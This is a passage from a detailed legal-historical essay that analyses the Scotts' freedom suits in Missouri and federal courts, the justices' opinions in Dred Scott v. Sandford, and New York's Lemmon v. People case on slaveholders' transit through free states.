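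Harriet Scott's claim rested solely on her residence at Fort Snelling. Lawrence Taliaferro, the government's Indian agent, took her there in 1835 and, according to the agreed statement, sold her to Emerson at the fort the next year. If the ban on slavery there was valid, Taliaferro arguably had no right to sell her. The couple's daughters also depended on Harriet's claim, because a child took the mother's status. Eliza was born on a steamboat north of Missouri and Lizzie at an army post inside the state. If Dred had won under Illinois law alone, his wife and children would have remained enslaved.

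Congress had banned slavery at Fort Snelling twice. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 prohibited it "forever" in the part of the Louisiana Purchase north of 36°30′, except in Missouri. In April 1836, about when Scott arrived, Congress created Wisconsin Territory, which included the fort, and extended the Northwest Ordinance's ban on slavery to it.

### Missouri precedent and the two trials

Since Winny's case, Missouri's highest court had held that an owner who went to live on free soil with a slave freed that person. Emerson had gone where the army sent him, but the court had already rejected military orders as an excuse in *Rachael v. Walker*, which concerned another officer at the same fort. Nobody had asked the court to reconsider these rulings since 1837. In the trial court, however, only one of 25 freedom suits filed in St. Louis from 1844 to 1846 ended in freedom, according to the Missouri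 State Archives.

On 6 April 1846 Dred and Harriet Scott filed separate petitions in St. Louis against John Emerson's widow, Irene. The family of Peter Blow, who had owned Dred before Emerson, later helped pay for the litigation and find lawyers.

At the first trial, on 30 June 1847, the Scotts had to prove that they had lived on free soil and that Mrs. Emerson was now holding them as slaves. Witnesses who had known them at the two posts established where they had lived. To prove who held them, their lawyer called Samuel Russell, a grocer, who testified that he had hired them from Mrs. Emerson. On cross-examination Russell admitted that his wife had made the arrangement and that he had only paid the money, to Mrs. Emerson's father. Judge Alexander Hamilton told the jury that this evidence was inadmissible. The jury found for Mrs. Emerson because the Scotts had failed to prove that she held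 them, and they remained enslaved to her.

Hamilton granted a new trial that December. Mrs. Emerson's lawyers asked the state's highest court to intervene, but it ruled in June 1848 that there was no final judgment to review. A crowded docket, a fire in St. Louis and a cholera outbreak then delayed the retrial until 12 January 1850. Meanwhile the sheriff hired the Scotts out and held their wages.

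For the second trial, Russell's wife, Adeline, testified by deposition that she had hired the couple from Mrs. Emerson. The defence now argued that military law governed army posts, so the ordinary bans on slavery did not apply there. A similar argument had failed against Rachael, and the jury found for Dred Scott.

Mrs. Emerson appealed. In February 1850 the two sides agreed to take only Dred's case forward and to let its outcome decide Harriet's. The agreement avoided a duplicate appeal, but it probably weakened Harriet's position. Her case raised the question of how Emerson could have bought a slave on free soil, and no appellate judge ever had to answer it.

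### Judge Scott's reasons for abandoning precedent

In 1850 the three judges of Missouri's highest court agreed to rule against Dred Scott, but William Napton, who was to write the opinion, put it off while he waited for a book. Wolff reports that Napton and a second judge, James Birch, meant to go further and hold the Missouri Compromise unconstitutional. Missouri had just begun to elect its judges, and by the time the court took the case up again, Hamilton Gamble and William Scott had replaced Napton and Birch. The third judge, John Ryland, remained. On 22 March 1852 the court reversed the jury's verdict by two votes to one.

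The Missouri Supreme Court Historical Society's *A Nation Divided, a State Divided, a Court Divided* (2022) reprints Judge Scott's opinion for the majority. He began with comity, writing that the states were foreign to one another in their domestic affairs and that none had to enforce laws hostile to its own institutions. He treated acts of Congress for a territory the same way, as local laws with no force inside a state. If Illinois and the United States wanted to enforce their bans on slavery, he argued, they could do it themselves. He called it "a humiliating spectacle" for a state's courts to confiscate the property of its own citizens at the command of foreign law.

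Judge Scott also argued that the old rule had no stopping point. If two days' hired work in Illinois could free someone, as in Julia's case, he asked why one day or six hours would not. Free soil surrounded Missouri on almost three sides, and an owner near the boundary might send a man across it to look for stray cattle. He rejected the answer that the courts would not go so far, because he thought that if they had a duty to enforce the foreign law at all, they had to enforce it fully.

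This criticism of the ruling about two days' work was fair, but it had little to do with a man who had spent about four years on free soil. Judge Scott could have adopted Kentucky's rule, which freed people whose owners had settled in a free state but not people who had only visited one. He would then have had to decide whether an officer on a long posting was more like a settler or a visitor. Instead, he rejected the foreign law altogether, and his reasoning covered settlers too, so Winny would have lost under it.

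His authorities did not support so broad a claim. He cited Lord Stowell's decision against Grace James, Shaw's tentative remark about people who went home willingly, and the Kentucky decision about Graham's musicians. All concerned people who had returned from temporary stays.

Judge Scott had a stronger argument when he denied that Emerson had consented to free anyone. Emerson had gone to his posts under orders and taken his servant with him, "as he very naturally supposed he had a right to do". Judge Scott argued that only the foreign law could turn that into consent. He was right that the consent was a fiction, but it had been one in most of the earlier cases too. He also did not address the court's answer to the same point in Rachael's case. His opinion names no earlier Missouri decision. The Missouri State Archives' *Guide to African American History* remarks on the absence of Winny's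 case, which had started the line of decisions.

Judge Scott treated comity as a matter of discretion that had to depend on circumstances. He did not claim that the earlier judges had misread the law, but wrote that "Times now are not as they were" when they decided their cases. He thought a "dark and fell spirit" about slavery had since taken hold of people and even whole states in the North and would end in the destruction of the government, so Missouri should do nothing to gratify that spirit. He added that slavery had done more harm to owners than to slaves, and that he was almost persuaded that God had used it to bring Africans into civilization.

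### Gamble's dissent

Gamble was a slaveholder, and in 1836 he had represented the losing side in Rachael's case. He now relied on that decision.

In *Scott v. Emerson*, Gamble argued that an owner who made Illinois a slave's home emancipated him there as surely as by signing a deed. Courts ask whether an emancipation was valid where it took place. If a Missouri owner freed people by will, as Missouri allowed, nobody would think they became slaves again by moving to a slave state that did not recognize emancipation by will. In Gamble's view, Illinois had as much right to exclude slavery as Missouri had to allow it, and an owner who chose to put his property under a law whose effect "he was bound to know" could not complain about the result.

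This was a good reply to the charge that Missouri was confiscating its citizens' property, since on Gamble's view the owner had given the property up. The comparison with a will is imperfect, because someone who frees people by will intends to free them. The comparison works only if one presumes, as Louisiana's judges had in Frank's case, that people consent to the legal consequences of what they do.

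Gamble put more weight on precedent. He listed eight Missouri decisions and added others from Louisiana, Mississippi, Virginia and Kentucky. He wrote that he would not have felt free to overturn them even if he had doubted them, because settled law on slavery was no different from settled law on any other subject. He shared much of Judge Scott's resentment of Northern abolitionists, but he thought that a judge should hold to rules that earlier judges had made in calmer times. Public feeling might have changed, he wrote, "but principles have not and do not change".

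Gamble overstated how uniform the old decisions were. His list includes the case of La Grange, who lost, and Kentucky's judges had narrowed their own rule by 1852. Still, his argument was stronger than the majority's. The majority's real reason for the change was political, and Missouri's legislature could have acted on it. Gamble noted that Louisiana had ended claims from residence by statute in 1846, but Missouri had passed no such act.

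The next day Mrs. Emerson's lawyers asked the trial court to return the Scotts to her, along with four years of their wages. Judge Hamilton refused and recorded no reason.

### The suit in federal court

Dred Scott could not usefully appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, because *Strader v. Graham* had just held that the Court could not review a state court's ruling on this question. His new lawyer, Roswell Field, therefore started again in federal court, which could hear disputes between citizens of different states. Irene Emerson's brother, John Sanford of New York, now claimed to own the family, though no record of a transfer to him survives. In November 1853 Scott, describing himself as a citizen of Missouri, sued Sanford (misspelled Sandford in the official report) in the federal circuit court in St. Louis. Field wanted a final ruling on whether residence on free soil freed a person permanently.

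Sanford objected that a Black man descended from slaves could not be a citizen. Judge Robert Wells overruled the objection. But in May 1854, after the lawyers read out their agreed statement, he told the jury that the law favored Sanford. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the appeal twice in 1856 and decided it on 6 March 1857.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, Chief Justice Taney first held that no descendant of Africans brought to the country and sold as slaves could be a citizen of a state in the constitutional sense, even if free. Scott therefore had no right to sue in a federal court, which would have been enough to end the case. But Taney gave a second reason for denying jurisdiction, that Scott could not be a citizen if he was still a slave, and on that basis he examined the claim from residence. Justice John McLean replied in dissent that nothing the majority had said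 beyond the question of jurisdiction had any authority.

### Taney on Illinois

Taney dealt with Rock Island in a few paragraphs, because he thought *Strader* had already settled the principle. Emerson had taken Scott into Illinois as a slave, held him there as a slave and brought him back as one. Taney therefore concluded that Scott's status depended on Missouri law, not Illinois law.

Scott's lawyers could answer that in *Strader* Kentucky's own judges had held that the musicians were slaves, whereas Missouri's judges had held for decades that people in Scott's position were free. Taney replied that whatever doubts there might once have been, Missouri's highest court had now "firmly settled" the matter against such claims. Scott had lost in the state court and could not have taken that judgment to the U.S. Supreme Court for review, and Taney also thought he was using a second suit to get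 around that rule.

*Strader* supports less of this than Taney suggested. That case came from a state court, whereas Scott's second suit began in a federal court, whose judges had to decide for themselves what Missouri law was. *Strader* required them to look to Missouri law but did not settle whether they should follow 28 years of earlier Missouri decisions or the decision of 1852. McLean made much the same point, writing that jurisdiction was the only question before the Court in *Strader*.

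### Why Fort Snelling needed a constitutional ruling

Fort Snelling was in federal territory, where an act of Congress banned slavery, and Scott was now suing in federal court. A federal judge could treat Illinois law as foreign to Missouri, but he could not so easily set aside an act of Congress, which was the law of his own government. If the act was valid, Scott had become free under federal law while he lived at the fort, and Missouri would be taking away a freedom Congress had given him. To hold that the Scotts had never become free there, Taney had to hold that Congress had no power to pass the ban.

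Taney read Congress's constitutional power to make "needful rules" for federal territory as covering only land that the states had ceded before or around the time of the Constitution's adoption. The United States bought Louisiana from France later. He also argued that the Constitution recognized slaves as property and gave Congress no more power over them than over other property. He added that a law depriving a citizen of his property merely because he had brought it into a particular territory "could hardly be dignified with the name of due process of law". He concluded that the ban on slavery was void, and that it would not have freed the Scotts even if Emerson had meant to settle there for good.

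That conclusion departed from a view of slavery that many Southern judges had shared. Mills in Kentucky had called slavery a product of local written law, and Shaw had based his decision in Med's case on the same idea. Taney answered that the law of nations did not apply between Americans and their own government. McLean relied instead on the wording of the Constitution's fugitive slave clause. It covers a person held to labor in a state "under the laws thereof", which suggests that the owner's right comes from that state's law. He asked whether an owner could reclaim someone who had escaped from a territory where no law allowed slavery.

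The justices who agreed that the ban was void gave different reasons. John Catron would not accept that Congress lacked power to govern the western territories. He had been a judge over some of that land for almost twenty years and had sentenced people to death there under laws Congress had made. He relied instead on the treaty of 1803, in which the United States had promised to protect the property of Louisiana's inhabitants until their land became a state. McLean thought the promise covered only slaves already held there in 1803, and that all of them had lived in what became slave states.

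Taney could have avoided ruling on the Missouri Compromise's ban on slavery. In *Strader* he had written that laws for governing a territory had no force outside it, which applied to the Missouri Compromise as much as to the Northwest Ordinance. His opinion in Scott's case states that "Scott and his family" were slaves under Missouri law when they returned. On the agreed facts Harriet had never lived in Illinois, so for her this can only mean that Missouri was free to disregard her time at Fort Snelling. If so, it did not matter whether the ban had been valid. Justice James Wayne defended ruling on the ban on the ground that the peace of the country required judges to settle the dispute over slavery in the territories.

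### Nelson's route through Missouri law

Nelson's opinion, in Howard's report, leaves open whether Scott was a citizen and whether the Missouri Compromise was valid, as Taney's could have done. Nelson thought the only question that mattered was the status under Missouri law of a slave who returned from a temporary residence on free soil.

Nelson reasoned that the states were equal and that each state's law stopped at its own border unless another state chose to give it effect. Missouri could therefore disregard Illinois law once Scott had left, just as Illinois had been free to disregard Missouri's slave law while he lived at Rock Island. Scott's lawyers relied on Huber's rule about personal rights, as Missouri's judges had in Winny's case. Nelson answered that Huber meant rights under the law of a person's domicile, which for Scott had always been Missouri.

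He applied the same reasoning to Fort Snelling and concluded that even a valid act of Congress for a territory could not change anyone's status inside a state. He argued that if Congress could abolish slavery in a territory, it could presumably establish it there too. If status under a territorial law followed a person everywhere, an owner could then bring slaves from that territory into Ohio and keep them enslaved. The comparison is ingenious but incomplete, because Ohio would have had a written ban on slavery to set against the territorial law, while Missouri had no statute against recognizing freedom that a person had gained elsewhere.

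The remaining question was what Missouri law was. Nelson could have relied on the 1852 judgment alone, which Missouri's court had followed twice since, but he also argued that it was consistent with almost all of the earlier decisions. Of about eight, he counted only two, Vincent's and Rachael's, in which the owner had not moved to free soil permanently, and he admitted that the court had abandoned its decision in Rachael's case.

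Nelson was too generous to Missouri's court. He seems to have missed Ralph's case, another in which the owner had not moved. He also passed over the reasoning of the decisions, some of which did not depend on the owner's plans. And he made the 1852 judgment appear limited to temporary stays, which it was not.

He had more support from courts in the border states of Kentucky, Virginia and Maryland, which had refused to free people who came back from temporary stays. Joseph Story, the leading American authority on conflicts between the laws of different places, had written to Lord Stowell that he entirely agreed with the decision against Grace James.

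### Military posting and domicile

Nelson treated Emerson's residence as temporary because the army could move him at any moment. Justice John Campbell, who made the argument more fully, accepted the older Southern decisions, including Winny's and Lydia's, as cases in which owner and slave had changed their domicile. But an officer who moved from fort to fort under orders, he reasoned, did not change his domicile without further evidence that he meant to. He found none in the agreed statement, which recorded only that Emerson had served at the two posts and then returned.

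McLean's answer was Missouri's own precedent. He thought that Rachael's case matched Scott's in every particular.

Benjamin Curtis, the other dissenter, had argued for the owner in Med's case twenty years earlier. He held that an officer could acquire a domicile where he was serving. If Emerson had set up a household at Fort Snelling and expected to stay indefinitely, it could have become his home even though he was subject to orders. Curtis considered two years' residence evidence that it had, and thought the trial judge should have let the jury decide. He also pointed out that the agreed statement did not mention where Emerson's home had been before. Nelson had assumed that it was Missouri. That assumption was unsafe, because the Missouri State Archives report that Emerson bought land in 1835 at what became Davenport, Iowa, and settled there after he left the army.

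Curtis thought domicile was the wrong test for a federal officer on federal land. In his view, one country's law should not ordinarily make a permanent change to the status of a foreigner who is passing through or has come for his health or on brief business. But Emerson was not a foreigner at Fort Snelling. He was stationed there for an indefinite time by the government that had made the law. Curtis reasoned that if the United States could not govern its own officers on its own territory, it could hardly govern anyone, so every state had to recognize the effect of federal law on Emerson and Scott.

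Curtis also explained why the decisions about Grace James and Med did not defeat Scott's claim. England and Massachusetts had only refused to help owners, whereas Congress had declared that slavery should not exist at Fort Snelling. The ban's only exception was for runaways, which implied that it covered people whose owners had brought them. A law of that kind ended a person's slavery, so Missouri had no slave status to revive. This is probably the best answer in any of the opinions to Southern courts' use of Shaw and Stowell. It depended on the ban being valid, and Curtis went on to argue that it was.

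McLean had a further objection that applied even if slavery could reattach. Stowell's rule required a voluntary return, and the agreed statement recorded only that Emerson had "removed" the Scotts to Missouri. McLean thought it would be a mockery of law to force people to go back and then treat their return as a choice.

### The Scotts' marriage

Curtis relied on the fact that Dred and Harriet had married at Fort Snelling with Emerson's consent, which other judges had mostly ignored. According to the Missouri State Archives, Taliaferro married them as a justice of the peace in a civil ceremony, which was unusual for enslaved people.

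Curtis reasoned that if the ban on slavery was valid, the Scotts were free when they married and could make a binding contract. A marriage valid where it takes place is normally valid everywhere. But a slave in Missouri could not have the legal rights of a husband, wife or parent. To hold the Scotts as slaves, Missouri had to dissolve their marriage and treat their children as illegitimate. Curtis thought this would violate the Constitution's clause forbidding states to impair the obligation of contracts.

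He also treated Emerson's consent to Scott's marriage as an act of emancipation. He could think of no clearer way for an owner to abandon his rights than to let a slave enter a marriage that only free people could legally make. The Supreme Court had similarly reasoned that an owner who left property to a slave by will implied the slave's freedom, because a slave could not own property.

Emerson almost certainly did not mean to free anyone by agreeing to the wedding, since he went on treating the couple as slaves. Curtis was again inferring consent from an act, as the courts in Louisiana and Kentucky had, although agreeing to a marriage is better evidence of how an owner regards someone than moving house is. The argument also depended on the claim from residence, because the marriage had legal force only if the Scotts were already free at Fort Snelling. But it added a reason why neither Emerson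 nor Missouri could afterwards deny their freedom. Curtis noted that Missouri's court had apparently not known about the marriage in 1852.

### Whether the federal court had to follow Missouri's change of mind

Nelson thought that federal judges had to apply Missouri law as the state's courts then interpreted it. "What court has not changed its opinions?" he asked. He argued that if later decisions did not count, a state's first ruling on any question would bind it forever.

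McLean could answer Nelson with one of the Court's own recent decisions. In *Pease v. Peck*, a Michigan case decided little more than a year earlier, Robert Grier had written for the Court that it need not follow a state court's latest decision if that court's decisions conflicted. He added that this was especially so where "an excited public opinion" had produced new doctrines that overturned safe precedent. This closely described *Scott v. Emerson*, but Grier joined Nelson's opinion without explaining why the rule no longer applied.

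McLean was also troubled that the 1852 decision applied retroactively. On the agreed facts, the Scotts had returned to Missouri in 1838, when its law made them free, and that remained the law for fourteen years. Louisiana's legislature, by contrast, had changed its rule only for future journeys. McLean accepted that a court overruling a decision normally treats it as having been wrong all along, but Missouri's judges had not found any error. They had refused to keep applying the rule because of the political situation, and he did not see how that could enslave people who were already free.

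Curtis agreed that Missouri law decided whether Missouri would recognize Scott's freedom, but he denied that the state's judges could change that law. Comity belonged to the state and not to its judges, he wrote, so they had to assume that Missouri accepted the ordinary rules between nations until a statute or an established custom showed otherwise. Judging how the state should respond to Northern hostility was the task of "diplomatists and legislators, not of judges". He added that federal courts regularly decided questions of general law for themselves when no state statute controlled the answer, and had done so even when a plaintiff had lost in a state court and sued again, as Scott had.

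Wolff, a later chief justice of Missouri, agrees with Curtis about the practice of the time, because federal courts then had no duty to follow a state's common law. But he thinks existing doctrine offered ways to stop Scott from trying the same case twice. Nelson's concern about the second suit was therefore reasonable, even if the precedents did not compel his answer.

Curtis conceded that he might not have called the Missouri court's decision wrong if the court had not known of the marriage and had held only that Emerson never acquired a domicile at Fort Snelling. But he would not follow a ruling that free-soil law had no effect even where the owner had settled permanently.

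### How the justices divided

| Justice | Effect of the stay on free soil | Ban on slavery at Fort Snelling |
|---|---|---|
| Taney | Still a slave under Missouri law | Void |
| Wayne | Joined Taney, and agreed with Nelson | Void |
| Catron | Agreed with Nelson about Illinois | Void |
| Grier | Agreed with Nelson | Void |
| Campbell | Still a slave, with no change of domicile | Void |
| Daniel | Still a slave, without relying on the 1852 judgment | Void |
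| Nelson | Still a slave under Missouri law | Not decided |
| McLean | Free | Valid |
| Curtis | Free because of Fort Snelling | Valid |

Seven justices held that Scott was still a slave, and six that Congress could not ban slavery at Fort Snelling. Six justices (Taney, Wayne, Catron, Grier, Campbell and Nelson) also looked to Missouri law to decide what effect Scott's time in Illinois had. Peter Daniel declined to consider the earlier Missouri judgment because Sanford had not formally pleaded it. This narrower ground, reliance on Missouri law, had as many supporters as the ruling on the Missouri Compromise. If five of them had also accepted Nelson's point about the reach of territorial laws, which Taney had made in *Strader*, the Court could have decided against the whole family without mentioning the Compromise.

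Catron went further than the rest on Illinois, writing that a slave became free there only if the owner became an inhabitant of the state. That is hard to reconcile with the decision ten years earlier that freed Jane Bryant and her children, whose owner was a Kentuckian.

The Scotts did not remain enslaved for long after the decision. Irene Emerson had married Calvin Chaffee, an antislavery congressman from Massachusetts, who learned of her connection with the case only weeks before the ruling. Because Missouri allowed only its own citizens to free a slave there, he transferred the family to Taylor Blow, a son of Dred's former owner. Irene agreed on condition that she receive the family's wages for the past seven years, about $750. Blow freed all four Scotts on 26 May 1857. Dred Scott worked as a hotel porter in St. Louis and died of tuberculosis in September 1858.

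### Nelson's reservation on transit

At the end of his opinion, Nelson noted that Scott's case did not raise the question of whether an owner had a right of transit with a slave "into or through a free State", on business or while exercising a federal right. He thought the answer would turn on the rights of citizens under the U.S. Constitution, and wrote that the Court would "be prepared to decide" the question when it arose.

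McLean, by contrast, thought that Illinois let slave owners pass through because it chose to, and that the decision belonged to the state alone. Nelson's reasoning supported this view, since he had insisted that each state controlled slavery within its borders. But he had always made an exception where the Constitution limited a state's power, and his closing remark gave opponents of slavery reason to fear that the Court would find such a limit on the free states.

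## Lemmon v. People and travellers between two slave states, 1852 to 1860

When Justice Nelson left open whether an owner had a right to cross a free state with a slave, a case raising that question was already pending in New York. It concerned eight enslaved people from Virginia who had landed in New York City in November 1852 to change ships for Texas. A judge freed them eight days later, and the state's highest court upheld his decision in March 1860. By then Virginia was paying for the owner's appeal, and opponents of slavery feared how the U.S. Supreme Court might rule.

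### Eight people on the way to Texas

Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon lived in Bath County, Virginia, and were moving to Texas with eight enslaved people whom Juliet had inherited. A school research pack by Hymson (2019) lists them as Emeline, aged 23, and Nancy, aged 20, each with a teenage brother, and four children between two and seven. The steamship *City of Richmond* took the party from Norfolk to New York, where they landed on the evening of 5 November. They spent the night in a boarding house at 3 Carlisle Street and planned to leave on the next suitable ship.

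Louis Napoleon, a Black abolitionist, applied for habeas corpus the next day. According to Gordan, he was a vice president of the American and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society. Hymson recounts that Napoleon had also used the writ in 1846, after he found a runaway named George Kirk chained up in a ship from Savannah. The captain cited a Georgia law to justify taking Kirk back, but a New York judge held that the law had no force outside Georgia and set Kirk free.

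Napoleon said in his petition that he could not get in to see the eight people, but that they wanted their freedom and did not want to go to Texas. He also alleged that Lemmon was a slave trader who meant to sell them there. Under oath, Lemmon denied this and said that his wife had never intended to keep anyone in New York, had landed there out of necessity, and would stay no longer than she had to.

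Napoleon's lawyers, Erastus Culver and John Jay, did not dispute Lemmon's account. They argued that even if it was all true, it gave the Lemmons no right to hold anyone. The judges at every level therefore had to assume that the family was in transit. They could not find, as the Illinois judges had in Robert Matson's case, that a supposed traveller had stayed too long.

### The nine months and their repeal

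New York had once expressly allowed travellers like the Lemmons to bring slaves into the state, under an act of 1817 whose main rules the legislature re-enacted in 1830. The act barred anyone from bringing in a person held as a slave "on any pretence whatsoever", except in listed cases, and freed anyone brought in unlawfully by an owner. One exception let an owner from elsewhere who was "traveling to or from, or passing through this State" keep a slave there for nine months, three months longer than in Pennsylvania. A slave who stayed longer became free. Another exception let families who lived in New York for part of the year bring slaves with them and take them away again.

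In 1841 the legislature repealed both exceptions, along with three others, and left the general rule in place. Culver told the court that the nine months had been meant for slaveholders who summered at the resort of Saratoga Springs.

The Lemmons' lawyers argued that the general rule still did not cover them, because "brought into this state" meant brought in to stay. On appeal their new lawyer, Charles O'Conor, made the same point by distinguishing carrying someone into New York from carrying them through it. He gave the example of an owner who caught a Virginia runaway in Vermont. Everyone agreed that the owner could take the runaway home across New York, so O'Conor argued that the legislature could not have thought of that as bringing a slave into the state.

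The statute's exceptions implied that carrying a slave through New York counted as bringing one in. Another section still made an exception for fugitives, which the legislature had not repealed. An owner taking home a runaway from Vermont would not have needed that exception if transit had never counted, and travellers would not have needed the one that protected them until 1841.

Jay also had an example from a slave state. Louisiana prosecuted a man named Williams for bringing in slaves whom Virginia had convicted of capital crimes. Two witnesses testified that he was only taking them on to Texas. The state's attorney general replied that merely bringing them into Louisiana broke the law, and in 1841 the court agreed and confiscated all 24 people.

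After that, the meaning of the state law was never in serious doubt. Even Justice Clerke, who wrote the main dissent in 1860, thought the statute plainly freed every slave whom an owner voluntarily brought into the state, even for a moment. Because the legislature had set the rule, the judges did not have to derive one for travellers from general principles, as Shaw had done for summer visitors to Massachusetts. The appeals were about whether the legislature had the power to pass such a law.

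### Judge Paine and the law of nations

Judge Elijah Paine of the Superior Court of the City of New York had expected an easy case because nobody disputed the facts. But the Lemmons' lawyers had found decisions suggesting that an owner merely passing through a free state kept his rights. Paine examined each decision in his opinion of 13 November 1852.

An Indiana judge had remarked in 1829 that a slaveholder could travel through any state with his slaves. Paine pointed out that this remark had not decided the case, because the owner was moving to Illinois, a free state, and the judge had released the people with him for that reason. Illinois's judges had relied on a right of passage when they upheld Julius Willard's fine, and Shaw had left the question open.

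Paine read these decisions as basing the traveller's right on the law of nations, which lets people cross a friendly country with their property. He accepted that rule but thought it covered only merchandise and other inanimate things. The law of nations, he reasoned, had begun as the law of nature applied to nations, and by the law of nature nobody could own another person. An owner who reached a state without slavery had no other law to rely on, and it gave the slave as much right to be free as it gave the owner to pass through.

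Paine's argument from the law of nature was the most vulnerable part of his opinion. Shaw had conceded that slavery was not contrary to the law of nations, and O'Conor could point out that English judges had enforced contracts for the sale of slaves, which they should have refused to do if the law of nature overrode every other law. Paine did not need the argument, because he also held that a state could pass a statute forbidding the entry of slaves and that New York had done so.

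Paine allowed that travellers had a stronger right if an overwhelming force, such as a storm, drove them into a country. Lemmon had sworn that his wife landed from necessity but had not said what the necessity was, and Paine refused to assume that it was of that kind. Judge Denio later took the necessity to be only that her ship was not going to the Gulf of Mexico.

### The subscription, the bond and the two states

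Paine felt sorry for the Lemmons, who in his view had lost their property through ignorance of the law. According to his brother, whom Gordan quotes, Paine started a subscription that paid them the full value of the eight people. In return, the Lemmons gave a bond on 24 November, promising to free the eight formally, on written request, once the last court that could hear the case had decided it. The request had to come from Paine and two New York businessmen, or any two of the three.

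The Lemmons had contracted to let all eight people go even if they won, so the eight people's freedom no longer depended much on the appeal. The litigation continued because Virginia and New York wanted a ruling. The governors of Virginia and Georgia denounced Paine's decision, and Virginia's legislature voted money to hire lawyers for an appeal. In 1855 New York's legislature voted money to defend the decision. Virginia hired O'Conor, and New York hired William Evarts, his main rival at the city's bar, with Joseph Blunt to assist Evarts.

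The appeal went first to the New York Supreme Court, which, despite its name, was not the state's highest court. In May 1857 both sides asked for a delay so that they could read the Dred Scott opinions. Presiding Justice Mitchell wondered whether a genuine dispute remained if the Lemmons had already received their money. In October Jay, who was no longer acting for either side, argued that the bond had reduced the case to a feigned dispute between two states. The judges heard the case anyway because the Lemmons had not yet formally freed anyone. Gordan suggests that the bond may have been a clumsy attempt to protect Paine's ruling by making an appeal pointless.

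That December the judges upheld Paine, with Justice Roosevelt dissenting. Mitchell held that a state could exclude slavery under its ordinary power to protect public welfare. He thought the case did not involve interstate commerce, because the Lemmons' sea voyage was over by the time Napoleon obtained the writ.

### The case for a right of transit

The New York Court of Appeals' *Lemmon v. The People* records that O'Conor and Evarts argued the final appeal in January 1860. O'Conor spent much of his time defending slavery, claiming that Black people could not sustain a civilized society without white rule. Clerke, who wrote in favor of O'Conor's client, called such discussion "totally inappropriate". O'Conor also made two constitutional arguments that did not depend on his defense of slavery.

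The first relied on Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. O'Conor argued that commerce included the movement of people and their belongings, and that only Congress could regulate it, so a state could not obstruct a traveller even if Congress had passed no law. In his view, a state could control trading within its borders and guard its citizens against dangerous people or goods, but it could not take the property of someone quietly passing through.

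O'Conor's other argument rested on the clause that gives the citizens of each state the "privileges and immunities of citizens in the several States". Lawyers usually read this as a promise of equal treatment, so that a Virginian in New York had the same rights as a New Yorker. O'Conor thought equal treatment gave little protection, because a state could burden its own citizens as heavily as it liked. The free states could then, he reasoned, confine slaveholders to the South by passing laws that applied to everyone. He concluded that the clause protected strangers from local law while they were travelling, but only for "the reasonable halt of a wayfarer". In his view, anyone who stayed longer became a citizen of New York and lost the protection.

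O'Conor needed that limit because without it his argument would have let slaveholders stay in New York as long as they liked. But the clause contains no such limit, and a temporary stay in another state did not ordinarily change a person's citizenship, so a Virginian who spent a month in New York on business was still a citizen of Virginia.

He also warned that a state with the power to end slavery on arrival could dissolve marriages the same way, freeing every wife whose husband brought her across the border. Evarts had a good answer in his general account of foreign law. New York recognized marriages from elsewhere because its own law provided for marriage, and it would not uphold a polygamous or incestuous marriage even if the couple's home state allowed it.

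Evarts argued that New York could not recognize slavery for a day without adopting much of the law that supported it. If someone took a slave from a traveller, New York's courts would have to order her return or award her value. If the traveller owed money, the sheriff would have to seize and sell her. A child born on the journey would be a slave born in New York. If the owner killed her while forcing her to obey, the courts would have to accept his ownership as a defence. Evarts said that comity had to cover "everything or nothing", and that New York should therefore refuse to recognize slavery at all.

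This proved somewhat less than Evarts claimed, because New York had never adopted a slave code even though it let visitors keep slaves there for up to nine months until 1841. Justice Wright, who agreed with Evarts about the result, noted that state law in those years gave an owner no help in restraining a slave. A state could therefore take a halfway position, though an owner there could do little if the slave walked away.

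### Denio on status, citizenship and commerce

The court affirmed Paine's order by five votes to three. Judge Hiram Denio wrote the narrower of the two opinions on the winning side (printed in full on the legal website Counsel Stack). He began by reasoning that every state could decide the status of "all persons who may at any time be within its jurisdiction", unless the U.S. Constitution prevented it. In his view, courts applied foreign law as a matter of comity only because they presumed that the legislature would want them to, and they could not presume this once the legislature had declared the opposite. Denio thought that the free states might have good reasons to accommodate Southern travellers, but that only legislators could act on them.

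Denio described a state's power more broadly than Taney had in *Strader*. Taney had written of a state's right over people domiciled within it. Denio needed the broader rule because the Lemmons were only passing through New York, and the eight people they held as slaves had never had a home there.

Denio found support for it in the fugitive slave clause. The men who wrote the Constitution knew about Somerset's case and expected several states to abolish slavery soon. In Denio's view, they assumed that a slave who reached such a state would become free even without the owner's consent to the journey, and they wrote the clause to keep runaways from becoming free that way. If a person who escaped would have become free without the clause, a person whose owner chose to bring them surely would too. Denio also thought it made practical sense to treat the two differently, because an owner could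 not always prevent an escape but could always decide not to travel through New York.

Denio added that if the framers of the Constitution had wanted to protect travelling slaveholders as well, they would probably have done so in the same place, rather than leaving lawyers to infer the protection from clauses about citizenship and trade.

He took the usual view that the Privileges and Immunities Clause guaranteed equal treatment. New York did not enforce gambling debts or loans at more than seven percent interest made within the state, and a visitor could not escape those rules by showing that such contracts were valid at home. Likewise, because no New Yorker could bring a slave into the state without freeing that person, a Virginian could not either.

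Denio wrote that O'Conor's reading "proves too much", because the clause sets no limit on how long a visitor may enjoy the privileges it secures, or for what purpose. If it let Juliet Lemmon hold slaves in New York for a night because Virginia allowed it, it would also let her hold them there for as long as she pleased, put them to work, and perhaps sell them to another visitor from a slave state. Denio accepted that the clause gave citizens complete freedom to enter and leave New York. Mrs. Lemmon could therefore travel wherever she wished, but nobody claimed that the eight were travelling as citizens.

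Denio was more cautious about commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court had struck down New York and Massachusetts taxes on passengers who arrived by sea, but he thought those laws had regulated commerce directly. New York's law against bringing in slaves applied whether or not the owner was engaged in commerce. He reasoned that a state law that affected commerce only incidentally remained valid until Congress passed a conflicting law. The Supreme Court had allowed Delaware to authorize a dam across a navigable creek for that reason.

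### Ships that did not land and ships in distress

Congress had passed laws licensing ships for the coasting trade, the trade by sea between American ports. Denio therefore thought that a New York judge probably could not have freed the eight if they had been crossing New York's waters in a licensed ship on a voyage between two slave states.

He made a similar allowance for a ship that had to land its passengers because of bad weather or an accident. The eight would then have been on New York soil, but their owner would not have chosen to put them there, so she would not have "brought" them as the legislature meant the word.

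Neither exception covered the Lemmons. No storm had driven them into port, and New York was not on the way from Norfolk to Texas. They had gone there because ships left its harbor for most American ports. Once they took rooms ashore, their journey was partly by sea and partly by land, a kind of journey that Congress had not regulated. Denio conceded, for the sake of argument, that Congress could protect such journeys by law, and that New York's statute might then have to yield.

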